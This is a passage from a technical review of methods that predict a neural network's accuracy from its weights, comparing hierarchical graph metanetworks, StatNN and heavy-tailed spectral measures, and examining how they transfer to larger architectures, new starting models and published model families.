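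### Why a second round of message passing did not fit

A flat graph metanetwork (GMN) works on the full parameter graph, so it keeps a vector for roughly every weight of the input network. During training it must also keep the vectors from every round of message passing, because it needs them to work out how to adjust its own weights. For an input network with L layers of width d, and a GMN that runs K rounds with vectors of length w, memory grows in proportion to

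L × d² × K × w

ViT-S/16, a common small vision transformer, has about 21.7 million parameters, and its graph has 19.8 million edges. Training with one round of message passing on this graph filled most of the memory of a 64 GB GPU. A second round did not fit, even with reduced numerical precision, batches of one network and the shortest vectors.

In one round, each neuron exchanges information only with its direct neighbors, but the most distant nodes in this graph are 27 edges apart. A flat GMN limited to one round can therefore combine information from distant layers only in the final average.

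### Pooling neurons into heads, layers and blocks

The hierarchical graph metanetwork (H-GMN) of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues spends one round on the full graph, then shrinks it. For a vision transformer, it works as follows:

1. It builds a parameter graph with separate nodes for each attention head, which the earlier graphs of Lim and colleagues did not have. The query and key weights for the same pair of channels share an edge, because a reordering leaves the function unchanged only if it moves both together.
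2. It runs one round of processing on this graph.
3. It merges the neurons of each head, and of each ordinary layer, into one node, and merges the edges between two such groups into one edge. A small learned function computes each merged vector from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the vectors in the group.
4. It runs further rounds on the resulting head graph.
5. It merges the heads within each layer and runs more rounds on the layer graph, usually with a graph transformer.
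6. It predicts accuracy from the layer graph.

ResNets have no heads, so the first merge gives a layer graph directly, and a second merge can combine the layers of each residual block. The graphs shrink enormously:

| Graph | ViT-S/16 nodes | ViT-S/16 edges | ResNet-18 nodes | ResNet-18 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parameter graph | 46,951 | 19,817,472 | 10,125 | 1,405,184 |
| Heads | 208 | 363 | – | – |
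| Layers | 88 | 123 | 43 | 50 |
| Residual blocks | – | – | 10 | 9 |

The ResNet-18 graph has far fewer edges than weights because one edge carries a whole 3×3 filter.

Means, maxima and standard deviations don't depend on order, so H-GMN keeps the permutation symmetry of flat GMNs. With k₁ rounds on the full graph and k₂ on a coarse graph, its memory use grows as

L × d² × (k₁ + 1) × w₁ + L × k₂ × w₂

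where w₁ and w₂ are the lengths of the vectors at the two levels. Only the first term depends on the width of the input network. With k₁ fixed at 1, extra rounds on the coarse graph cost almost nothing.

The single round on the full graph still takes a lot of memory for the largest transformers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore designed a version that updates each weight's vector from the averages over its row, its column and its whole matrix, which cut training memory by about 60%. Of the metanetworks they compared, all with the same number of learned parameters, only the H-GMN with this version could process an 86-million-parameter ViT on a single GPU. The tests on larger networks use this version.

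This design ranges from summarising every layer before any message passing, which is close to StatNN, to never merging anything, which is a flat GMN.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues first tested whether merging helps on a quantity with a known formula. They had metanetworks estimate a rough upper limit on how strongly a ResNet-18 can amplify a small change in its input:

σ(first layer) × product over blocks of (s + product of σ over the block's layers) × σ(last layer)

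Here σ is the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and s is the same factor for the block's skip connection. An H-GMN with one round each for neurons, layers and blocks did about as well as a flat GMN with three rounds on the full graph, using a fifth of the training data.

Merging also improved accuracy prediction when all the input networks shared one architecture. On a zoo of ViT-S/16 networks, a small H-GMN with about as many learned parameters as the flat GMN had a τ of 0.936, against 0.804 for the flat GMN and 0.877 for StatNN. Merging seems to help mainly by letting information travel between distant layers. On tiny transformers trained on MNIST, where deeper flat GMNs fit in memory, going from two rounds to eight raised the flat GMN's τ from 0.856 to 0.916, almost level with H-GMN's 0.919.

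On ResNet-18s, H-GMN did as well without message passing between neurons (0.898 against 0.893 with all the training data, and 0.851 against 0.850 with a tenth of it). Summarising each layer and then relating the summaries to one another was enough for that zoo.

### The Varying ViT zoo

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues cut transformers of many sizes out of eight pretrained ones. All eight are public versions of ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks, 768 channels and about 86 million parameters. They differ in pretraining data and methods.

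The cutting follows *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which starts small networks from selected weights of large ones. The small network keeps the first few blocks of the large one and some of the channels within each block. The same channels have to be kept throughout, because residual connections add each channel to its counterpart in later layers. A 5-million-parameter ViT trained on CIFAR-100 reached 81.4% accuracy from consistently selected weights, 77.4% from inconsistently selected ones and 72.3% from random weights. Xu and colleagues took evenly spaced channels by default, while Kalogeropoulos and colleagues kept the channels, heads and hidden neurons with the largest weights.

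There are 210 possible architectures, which combine ten widths from 192 to 768 channels, seven depths from 6 to 12 blocks, and hidden layers two, three or four times as wide as the block's input. The zoo includes 59 of them with 2.0 to 48.4 million parameters and nine with 60.3 to 85.9 million. The largest is the full ViT-B/16.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues fine-tuned each smaller architecture on CIFAR-100 16 times, twice from each starting model, and each larger architecture eight times. They varied the optimizer, learning rate, weight penalty and batch size. After discarding one run that diverged, they had 1,015 models in the Varying ViT zoo, with five snapshots of each.

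The training set has 12 runs of each of 53 smaller architectures. The other six smaller architectures, with 2.4 to 33.5 million parameters, are used to test transfer to new designs of similar size to those in the training set, and the nine largest are used to test transfer to larger models.

### Results on new and larger architectures

The middle row of the table includes only the larger architectures with at most about 73 million parameters, 1.5 times as many as the largest training network.

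| Test networks | StatNN τ | StatNN R² | Flat GMN τ | Flat GMN R² | H-GMN τ | H-GMN R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen architectures, familiar size | 0.795 | 0.554 | 0.577 | 0.491 | 0.849 | 0.941 |
| Larger, up to 1.5 times | 0.481 | −0.481 | 0.223 | −1.286 | 0.324 | 0.497 |
| All larger | 0.445 | −1.112 | 0.079 | −2.444 | 0.207 | 0.046 |

On new architectures of familiar size, H-GMN orders about 92% of pairs correctly, and its estimates are close to the true accuracies. A version that merges neurons directly into layers did slightly better, with a τ of 0.863 and an R² of 0.962. This is good evidence for transfer to new combinations of width, depth and hidden size, but all six new architectures come from the same grid as the 53 used in training, so most of them probably closely resemble some of those 53.

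The scores also pool networks of different sizes. Like Lim and colleagues, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues don't include a baseline that uses only the architecture, so it is unclear how much of the ranking comes from size alone.

The flat GMN scored low partly because its vectors had to be short enough to fit on the GPU. The results on MNIST transformers suggest that it would also do better with more rounds.

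All three predictors got much worse on the larger networks. H-GMN's share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 92% to 60%, StatNN's from 90% to 72% and the flat GMN's from 79% to 54%. The 360 test snapshots come from only 72 training runs, the same as the number of ResNets at each width in the 2020 tests, so chance alone could again give a τ of about 0.08. The flat GMN's τ of 0.079 is no better than chance, while H-GMN's is weak but probably not due to chance.

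Scores also fell as network sizes moved further from those in the training set. Only two architectures in the grid, the full ViT-B/16 and the same network minus one block, have more than 1.5 times as many parameters as the largest training network. Including them lowers H-GMN's R² from 0.497 to 0.046. If accuracies vary about as much among these two as among the rest, H-GMN's average squared error must be roughly five times as large on these two as on the rest.

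### Good ranking with bad estimates, and the reverse

StatNN has the best τ on the larger networks, yet its R² is far below zero. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found that it spreads its predictions too widely. Its squared errors are therefore large, even though it orders the networks fairly well. H-GMN's predictions have about the right spread, but it systematically underestimates the accuracy of the largest networks.

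StatNN is therefore better for choosing among large networks, and H-GMN is better for estimating their accuracy, although H-GMN barely beats the constant guess over the full range of larger sizes.

Measuring the accuracy of a few large networks would make it possible to correct both kinds of error. H-GMN would still rank the networks poorly, so StatNN might well become the better choice for both purposes.

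In the middle row, H-GMN has an R² of 0.497 but a τ of only 0.324. R² is never higher than the squared correlation between predictions and true values, so the correlation must be at least 0.70. One possible explanation for such a strong correlation with a low τ is that H-GMN recognised the runs that went badly but could hardly order the successful ones. The third row of the first section's table on τ and R² shows a more extreme form of the same pattern.

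### Size was not the only thing that changed

The larger networks also have a much higher mean accuracy, 0.83 against 0.55 in the training set, and 64% of them are more accurate than every smaller network in the test sets. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that the predictors therefore had to extrapolate to both larger networks and higher accuracies. H-GMN's underestimates could come from the difference in size or in accuracy, since a predictor trained on few networks with accuracies above 0.8 might also underestimate a small network that accurate.

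Ma and colleagues warn of the same kind of confound in tests on wider networks. If the quality of the input networks changes with width, a change in the metanetwork's score may reflect that instead of their size. In the Varying ViT zoo, one could partly separate the effects of quality and size by scoring only the 36% of larger networks whose accuracy doesn't exceed that of the best smaller ones. One could also train the predictor on small networks with a wider range of accuracies.

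The cutting probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. A 2-million-parameter network in this zoo has lost almost all of its parent's weights, while the largest has lost none, so the larger networks are also less damaged. Public models of different sizes don't differ in this way, because developers usually pretrain each size separately.

In other respects the test is easier than a real change of size. Networks trained from scratch tend to have smaller weights when they are wider, as explained earlier. Here every network starts with weights from a parent with 768 channels, so much of that difference is missing. The training set could also include both the full width and the full depth, because a network with all 768 channels but only six blocks can have as few as 29 million parameters, and narrow networks can have all 12 blocks. However, no training network combines full width and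 full depth with the widest hidden layers.

The largest test network has less than twice as many parameters as the largest training network, yet predictions were already poor at that size. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and say that transfer to much larger architectures is outside the scope of their work.

### How a starting model dominates the weights

All eight starting models appear in both the training and test sets of the Varying ViT zoo. Fine-tuning usually changes a network's weights only slightly, so the test networks are likely to have weights close to those of networks in the training set.

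Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, measured how little fine-tuning changes a network's weights. They pretrained ten ViT-S networks, seven with labels and three with a contrastive method that needs no labels, and fine-tuned each one in 24 ways on CIFAR-100. Among the networks that trained reasonably well, the average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between weights) from a fine-tuned network to its own pretrained network was 325, while the pretrained networks were on average 2,753 apart.

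Networks fine-tuned with AdamW, a variant of Adam, moved 448 on average from their starting weights, while those fine-tuned with plain SGD moved only 3.2, about a thousandth of the distance between two starting models. The traces of good or bad fine-tuning in the SGD networks are therefore tiny compared with the differences between networks from different starting models.

These differences make the parent very easy to identify. *The Reference Matters* (2026) pooled 2,988 networks fine-tuned from three ViT-B parent models with the same architecture, and reports that a standard clustering method, applied to the raw weights of a single layer, sorted every network by parent correctly. A metanetwork can therefore learn separate rules for the descendants of each parent, and these rules may be useless for those of a new parent.

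### A starting model missing from training

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested this on their other transformer zoo, which has 728 ViT-S/16 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, so architecture, size and dataset stay the same. The networks were fine-tuned from five starting models. Three are public, and Falk and colleagues pretrained the other two from scratch, one with labels and one with the contrastive method. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained the predictors on networks from four starting models and tested them on all 124 networks from the fifth, which was one of Falk and colleagues' two and is labelled "sl".

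| Test networks | StatNN τ | StatNN R² | Flat GMN τ | Flat GMN R² | H-GMN τ | H-GMN R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar starting models, pooled | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.821 | 0.783 | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| The same, within each starting model | 0.600 | 0.804 | 0.627 | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.886 |
| Unseen starting model | 0.003 | −0.048 | 0.109 | −0.384 | 0.203 | −0.109 |

In the second row, τ is the average of the four separate scores, and R² is computed after subtracting each group's mean. This row is the fairer comparison for the last row, because the unseen group also has only one parent.

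H-GMN falls from an average τ of 0.802 to 0.203, so it orders 60% of pairs correctly instead of 90%. StatNN orders the networks no better than chance. All three have a negative R².

StatNN's R² is the closest to zero, even though its ranking is useless for choosing between these networks. Its predictions must have been nearly constant and, on average, close to the right level, which could easily be luck.

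The second row also narrows down the cause, because R² hardly changes when the group means are removed. The predictors had therefore not only memorised a typical accuracy for each parent's descendants but also learned to tell better from worse fine-tuning within a group, though what they learned did not carry over to the new parent.

StatNN's average τ is only 0.600 almost entirely because of one familiar group, the descendants of the contrastive model. Its τ was −0.092 on that group and 0.785 to 0.882 on the other three. On the same group, the flat GMN had a τ of 0.160 and H-GMN 0.777. StatNN can therefore fail on the descendants of a parent it has trained on, while H-GMN learned to rank them from examples. H-GMN had no examples from the new parent, and most of its advantage disappeared there.

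H-GMN did badly on both larger networks and the new starting model, with a τ of about 0.2 on each. StatNN had the best ranking on larger networks but the worst on the new starting model. A good result on one test is therefore no reason to expect a good result on the other.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues held out only one of the five starting models, so the result may partly reflect something unusual about it. The predictors also had only four starting models to learn from. Two of the three public ones were pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the same family of recipes, and one of these was then trained further on ImageNet-1k, so the four may amount to only about three distinct examples. A metanetwork trained on dozens of starting models might learn signs of good fine-tuning that they all share. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues consider transfer across pretraining runs an open problem.

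### Evidence from another task

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, found a similar effect when predicting which classes a model was trained on, rather than its accuracy. They call a starting model and all its descendants a model tree. They trained each of 500 small ResNets to recognise 25 classes chosen at random from 50, then used a linear model to predict those 25 classes from the weights.

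The linear model was right 84.4% of the time when all the ResNets started from the same network, which had trained for only one epoch on other classes. Its accuracy was 50.2%, about the same as guessing, when each ResNet started from its own random weights.

Part of this difference must come from neuron order, because only networks that share a starting model keep their neurons in roughly corresponding positions. But H-GMN, which has permutation symmetry built in, fails on a new starting model, so separate pretraining runs must also differ in other ways that affect prediction.

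More varied training data did not help the linear model either. Horwitz and colleagues trained it on 350 networks from one tree, then added equal numbers from three other trees, one tree at a time. Its accuracy on the first tree went from 0.844 to 0.752, then 0.686, then 0.724. Training a separate predictor for each tree worked better. A more flexible metanetwork might handle mixed trees better, as H-GMN did on its four familiar starting models.

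Training a separate predictor for each tree could be practical because public models are concentrated in a few trees. Among about 250,000 Hugging Face models with information about their pretraining, Horwitz and colleagues found that 20 trees covered half, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models covered over 70%. The clustering result in *The Reference Matters* suggests that assigning a model to its tree could be easy, at least when the candidate trees are known. But each predictor would still need accuracy measurements from many networks in its tree, and a newly released starting model has no descendants to measure.

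## Spectral measures compared across published model families

The predictors described so far were all trained on networks of known accuracy. Spectral measures need no training because they are fixed formulas applied to a single weight file. Like the StatNN baseline of Unterthiner and colleagues, they reduce each layer to a few numbers. Researchers have mostly tested them on published models of several sizes, not on small networks cut out of large ones.

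### From a weight matrix to an exponent

A weight matrix W stretches its input more in some directions than in others. The squares of these stretching factors are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which make up the layer's spectrum. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 768 eigenvalues. Reordering neurons doesn't change them, so spectral measures have permutation symmetry without any special design. But each spectrum describes only one matrix, not how a layer's outputs line up with the next layer's inputs.

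Before training, the weights are random and the eigenvalues fall within a limited range. Training usually produces some much larger eigenvalues, which give the histogram a long tail on the right. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, fitted a power law to this tail:

density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α), for λ between λ_min and λ_max

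Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The fitting program chooses λ_min, where the tail begins, to get the closest fit. Doubling λ divides the density by 4 if α is 2 and by 16 if α is 4, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. They theorize that training builds correlations from the data into the weights at many scales, which makes the tail heavier. Better networks should therefore have a smaller α, down to about 2.

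One measure for a whole network is the average α of its layers. Another is weighted alpha, the average over layers of α × log₁₀ λ_max. Lower values of both should mean better networks.

As an example, take two layers with four eigenvalues each, all of them in the tail. Ignoring the upper limit, the standard estimate of the exponent from n eigenvalues is

α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(λᵢ / λ_min))

For layer A in the table, the sum is 4.16, so α = 1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96.

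| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer B, weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 8, 12 |
| α | 1.96 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| log₁₀ λ_max | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| Weighted alpha | 1.77 | 1.35 | 3.04 |

Layer A scores better on α, and layer B scores better on weighted alpha. Doubling the weights of layer B doesn't affect α but more than doubles weighted alpha. If a normalization layer followed layer B, this doubling would hardly change the network's output, yet the network would score much worse on weighted alpha.

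At best, either measure alone can rank networks correctly by accuracy. To estimate the accuracy itself, Martin and colleagues had to fit a line to networks of known accuracy, separately for each family.

### Rankings within and across families

Martin and colleagues compared several spectral measures with the published accuracies of well-known image classifiers. The table gives Kendall's τ. All scores in this section are signed so that 1 means a measure ranks the models perfectly, with lower values of the measure predicting better models. The measures in the two norm columns are the logarithm of the sum of the eigenvalues and the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, each averaged over layers.

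| Family | Networks | Sum of eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalue | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the largest group, weighted alpha puts about 95% of pairs in the right order, compared with 90% for the norms. The perfect scores come from very few networks. Four networks have only 24 possible orders, so a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. The networks within a family also differ mainly in size. The five ResNets have between 18 and 152 layers, and the deepest is the most accurate, so counting layers would probably rank them as well as any of these measures.

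Martin and colleagues also analysed a much larger collection of over 400 models, but their summary covers only 108 networks. These come from architectures that had at least five networks and a correlation in the expected direction. Because the summary leaves out the architectures where the measures failed, we cannot tell from it how often the measures work.

Comparisons between families are harder because typical values of α depend on the architecture. In the deepest ResNet, α stays near 2 in most layers, while in DenseNets, which connect each layer to many later ones, it can reach about 8. Martin and colleagues therefore advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

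Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, repeated the comparison with both the old weight files and those that the same software library offered in May 2026. They also proposed a new measure that uses only the final layer. They derived it from a Bayesian score for how well a network's features fit its training data. With its one free constant set from the weights, it equals a fixed number plus

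½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which also ranges from −1 to 1, with accuracy on ImageNet.

| Networks | Weighted alpha | Final-layer measure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, old weights | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| ResNets, 2026 weights | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets pooled, old weights | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Eight convolutional families pooled, 2026 weights | −0.53 | 0.71 |
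| Vision transformers pooled | −0.07 | −0.14 |

The drop from 1.00 to 0.20 is strong evidence against treating weighted alpha as a general measure of quality, because the architectures are the same and only the weights changed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights were in some sense over-regularized because developers had tuned them so hard for accuracy. The drop may also have occurred because the library had new weights for only some of the ResNets, in which case the group would mix two training recipes. In the larger pool of eight families, networks with a lower weighted alpha tended to be less accurate.

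The final-layer measure did better on those eight families, but the 0.71 excludes vision transformers and families that use dropout just before the final layer. The measure had no useful correlation with accuracy in either of these groups. VGGs are in the second group, which explains the −0.48 in the third row.

Even where the new measure works, it only weakly supports the idea that heavier tails are better. In the earlier example, the ratio of means is 1.33 for layer A and 1.08 for layer B, so layer B scores better on this measure, while layer A scores better on α. A layer with no tail, whose eigenvalues were all equal, would have the best possible score. Wilson and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model of heavy-tailed spectra and found that the score is best at an intermediate heaviness and gets worse with heavier tails.

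### A trend that reverses when depths are mixed

A 2020 contest on predicting generalization provided about 150 image classifiers in groups of fixed depth. Networks within a group differed mainly in training settings such as batch size, dropout and the penalty on large weights, so researchers could use them to separate the effects of size and training. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, split weighted alpha into its two parts, α and log λ_max, and tested each on these networks.

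Among the 54 networks trained on SVHN, those with a lower α tended to be more accurate within each of the four groups, with an average τ of 0.63. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, this trend reversed, an example of Simpson's paradox. The trend for the largest eigenvalue also reversed. Networks with a lower value tended to be less accurate within the groups, where τ averaged −0.36, but more accurate in the pooled data.

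Six invented networks show how this can happen. Within each network, all layers have the same spectrum to keep the arithmetic simple, so weighted alpha is the product of the two parts.

| Network | Layers | Accuracy | α | log₁₀ λ_max | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 80% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.80 |
| B | 7 | 78% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.86 |
| C | 7 | 76% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.88 |
| D | 13 | 90% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
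| E | 13 | 88% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.56 |
| F | 13 | 86% | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.38 |

Ranking by α orders the networks correctly within each depth. But every 13-layer network has a higher α than every 7-layer one, so all nine pairs that mix depths are ranked in the wrong order. Only 6 of the 15 pairs are ranked correctly, and τ is −0.2. Choosing the network with the lowest α would select A, which is ten points less accurate than D.

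Ranking by the largest eigenvalue orders the nine pairs of different depths correctly and the six same-depth pairs incorrectly, so τ is 0.2. Among networks of the same depth, it always ranks the worst one first, even though it looks better overall.

Weighted alpha orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, so τ is 0.6, but it ranks the three deep networks in reverse and selects F, the worst of them. A measure with a good pooled score can therefore be useless for choosing between networks of the same size.

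Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted alpha corrects the paradox because each of its parts makes up for the other's weakness. Their results on the SVHN networks support this, with an average τ of 0.53 within groups and no reversal when the groups are pooled, but results on the contest's 96 CIFAR-10 networks do not. In five of the six CIFAR-10 groups, weighted alpha explained at most 4% of the variance in accuracy, and in the sixth its τ was −0.70. Plain α had the expected direction in all six groups, with an average τ of 0.41, so it is more dependable when depth is fixed, although not very accurate.

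OpenAI's early language models show a similar split. GPT and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on more and better text. Martin and colleagues give these values:

| Model | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT | 7.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 9.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 9.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 7.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | 7.17 |

Weighted alpha puts the three larger GPT-2 models in the expected order but ranks the original GPT above all of them. This happens because the largest eigenvalues in some of GPT's layers are unusually small, which lowers its score, and a lower score is supposed to indicate a better model. Average alpha correctly ranks GPT-2 small above GPT but hardly distinguishes the larger models, at 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL.

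### Is the tail really a power law?

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but other distributions can look nearly straight over a short range. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) cites a 2009 finding that no statistical test reliably separates a power law from a log-normal distribution unless the dataset is exceptionally large. A single layer has at most a few thousand eigenvalues, and only some are in the tail. The paper still uses the power law, and identifies heavy-tailed matrices by comparing it with an exponential distribution, which is much easier to rule out than a log-normal.

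Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, call power laws unusually strong indicators of model quality, but note that a truncated version can fit weight spectra more informatively. It multiplies the power law by an exponential factor, so that the density falls faster among the largest eigenvalues:

density ∝ λ^(−β) × e^(−cλ)

The estimate of α is also least reliable at the large values that matter most for finding bad models. Martin and colleagues say their fitting method works very well for α between 2 and 4 but is imprecise for larger values. Many layers of the original GPT have an α above 6. Martin and colleagues argue that a value this large still indicates a poorly trained layer, even if the exact number means little. Martin and Mahoney left layers with an α of 8 or more out of the network average, so the worst-fitting layers may not affect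 it.

Even if the fitted distribution is wrong, α can be useful because it may still be a fair summary of how far the tail extends. On the SVHN contest networks, the size of the misfit (the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions) had an average τ of 0.66, slightly above the 0.63 for α. Those networks had layers of equal width, so the number of eigenvalues does not explain the result. When widths differ, however, the misfit tends to shrink as the number of eigenvalues grows, because there is less random scatter, so a wider network could score better without being better trained.

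### Language models: quality, size or training time

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) ran the largest controlled test on language tasks, reported in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, which appeared at a 2023 conference as *Test accuracy vs. generalization gap*. They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of training text, learning rate, width and depth. They measured quality with BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with human reference translations.

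Measures based on the shape of the spectrum ranked the models' test performance well when only the learning rate or only the amount of training text varied. When the amount of text varied, several came close to a perfect ranking. The models in each comparison were the same size, so these measures must reflect something about how well each model was trained. Norm-based measures mostly tracked the gap between training and test performance, and often ranked test performance in reverse.

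The overall trend reversed when Yang and colleagues added models trained with very large learning rates. They say that the theory applies to well-tuned models, and that on badly tuned ones the measures can correlate with performance in the wrong direction. This is a serious limitation for anyone assessing a downloaded model, because they are trying to find out whether it was trained well.

Depth gave no useful test, because translation quality hardly changed between four and eight layers.

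Yang and colleagues then applied the measures to 51 published transformers. Eight families, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, had three to five models each, and a further series had 24 small BERT models. The test assumed that larger or deeper models are better, so the correct order was the order of size. None of the measures had a particularly strong rank correlation with this order, although shape-based measures generally did better than norms. Even a perfect correlation would have shown only that a measure could recover the number of parameters, which can be read directly from the model file.

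The 24 small BERT models combine six depths with four widths, so they show how a measure changes with each. The constant c of the truncated power law, which should be lower for better models, correctly fell with width but wrongly rose with depth. The misfit of the truncated power law had the right trend with both, although its trend with width could come partly from the larger number of eigenvalues. Yang and colleagues identify a similar problem with stable rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest), which rises with width simply because the matrices are bigger.

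Wilson and colleagues tested their final-layer measure on much newer and larger language models:

| Family | Models | Parameters | Benchmark | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 | 410 million to 12 billion | LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | 2 billion to 397 billion | MMLU-Pro (exam-style questions) | 0.77 |

This doesn't seem to be strong evidence that the measure predicts quality, though Wilson and colleagues call it that. A random order of six models would score at least 0.66 about 9% of the time and at least 0.77 about 5% of the time. The models in both families again vary in size, and parameter count would probably rank them at least as well. Values from this version of the formula also aren't strictly comparable between models whose final layers differ in width, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge.

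The spectral measures' correlations are much higher when a single model is followed through training. Across saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the final-layer measure correlated with test error at 0.986 and 0.965, respectively. As with SANE's scores on ResNet-18 snapshots, training time alone could explain this, because a language model's test error usually falls steadily during training.

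ResNets are a harder test because their test error can rise again when they overfit. The measure followed this rise closely, but only when Wilson and colleagues set its free constant from the checkpoint with the lowest test error, which takes test data to find. When they set the constant from the weights of each checkpoint, the correlation was very poor.

The choice of layer also matters. Wilson and colleagues also computed the measure for the attention matrices in each Pythia model. It followed quality closely at every layer of Pythia-2.8B, but at most layers of Pythia-12B it correlated strongly in the wrong direction.

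The best evidence that spectral measures can separate good from bad networks of the same size therefore comes from controlled experiments, specifically those on the translation models with ordinary learning rates and those testing α on the contest networks. On published language models, the scores could come almost entirely from differences in size, and the scores within a single run could come from training time. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wilson and colleagues compared language models of equal size from different developers, the comparison someone choosing between two downloaded models would need.

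## Why predictors fail on networks unlike their training examples

Seven lines of work have tested whether performance predictors that read only a network's weights transfer to unfamiliar networks. The table gives the main predictor's result for each, with two rows for vision transformers. "Training networks" counts separately trained networks, not snapshots, and a dash means no single figure applies.

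| What changed | Weights per input network | Training networks | Familiar networks | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset of small CNNs | 4,970 | 15,000 | τ 0.91 | τ 0.71 |
| Architecture of small CNNs | 2,500 to 5,000 | – | τ 0.91 | τ 0.59 |
| Networks used to train a token encoder | 12 million | 2,000 public models | R² 0.92 | R² 0.69 |
| Width, up to 2 times | up to 88,000 | about 11,000 | τ 0.91 | τ 0.78 |
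| Width, up to 42 times | – | – | – | almost no loss at best |
| Size of vision transformers | 2–48 million, then 60–86 million | 636 | τ 0.85 | τ 0.21 |
| Starting model of vision transformers | 22 million | about 420 | τ 0.80 | τ 0.20 |
| Published weights of the same ResNets | 12–60 million | none | Spearman 1.00 | Spearman 0.20 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other. Two use a metric other than τ, and the row for widths up to 42 times has no score. The token-encoder row compares two different encoders, each with a newly fitted linear predictor. The two rows on small CNNs include many failed training runs, which are easy to tell from successful ones. The last row is for weighted alpha, a fixed formula, and covers only a handful of networks.

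Even so, how much a predictor loses clearly doesn't depend only on how much the networks change. Ma and colleagues trained graph metanetworks on networks of one small width and tested them on networks up to 42 times as wide, which multiplies the weights between hidden layers by up to about 1,760. Their best combination of metanetwork and input networks lost almost nothing. But Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' predictor lost most of its ability to rank networks when tested on transformers less than twice the size of the largest in training. Five explanations seem plausible, and each accounts for some of these results but not others.

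### Accuracies outside the training range

If the new networks are all more accurate than the ones a predictor was trained on, the predictor may still rank them well but underestimate their accuracies. Its accuracy estimates should therefore fail before its rankings do.

Several results fit this pattern. In tests by Lim and colleagues, the Deep Meta-Classifier still had a τ of 0.76 on wider CNNs, but its R² was only 0.39. StatNN ordered 72% of pairs correctly on the larger vision transformers, which were much more accurate than the training networks, but its R² was −1.1.

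A shift in accuracies can also lower τ even if the predictor's errors don't change. If those errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the predictor will almost always rank two networks correctly when their accuracies are 30 points apart, but only about 61% of the time when they are 2 points apart. A test set in which all the networks perform well has many such close pairs.

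The test on an unseen starting model is the clearest exception. StatNN's R² was −0.05, so its estimates were about as good as a constant guess, but it ordered the networks no better than chance. A shifted accuracy range would have made the estimates too high or too low overall before it affected the ordering.

### Traces of the training recipe and the starting model

A predictor can also do well without assessing how good a network is. If high learning rates usually led to low accuracy in its zoo, it can detect signs of a high learning rate and predict low accuracy. This approach fails on networks where the same signs accompany a different accuracy.

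In *Classifying the Classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) found direct evidence that weights contain such signs. They collected 320,000 snapshots of 16,000 image classifiers with varied datasets, optimizers and architectures, and trained metanetworks, including the Deep Meta-Classifier, to identify these properties of the training setup. The metanetworks could infer a good deal about the setup from a short run of consecutive weights. As earlier sections described, the number of training epochs can also be predicted from SANE's codes, and a transformer's starting model can be identified from a single layer.

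The traces that training settings leave in the weights can make transfer look better as well as worse. Unterthiner and colleagues drew the settings for all four datasets from the same ranges, and a learning rate that ruins training on MNIST probably ruins it on CIFAR-10 too. Some of the τ of 0.71 across datasets may therefore come from the predictor detecting bad settings. A baseline that used only the settings would show how much.

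Predictors can't use hyperparameters as a clue to performance when every network in a zoo shares them. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues criticise such zoos because the remaining differences in performance are mostly noise from the random seed. But *Hyper-Representations* found that predictors' rankings of networks carried over from MNIST to SVHN in zoos whose networks differed only in their seed. Hyperparameters can't explain that result, although training time might if the zoos mixed early and late snapshots.

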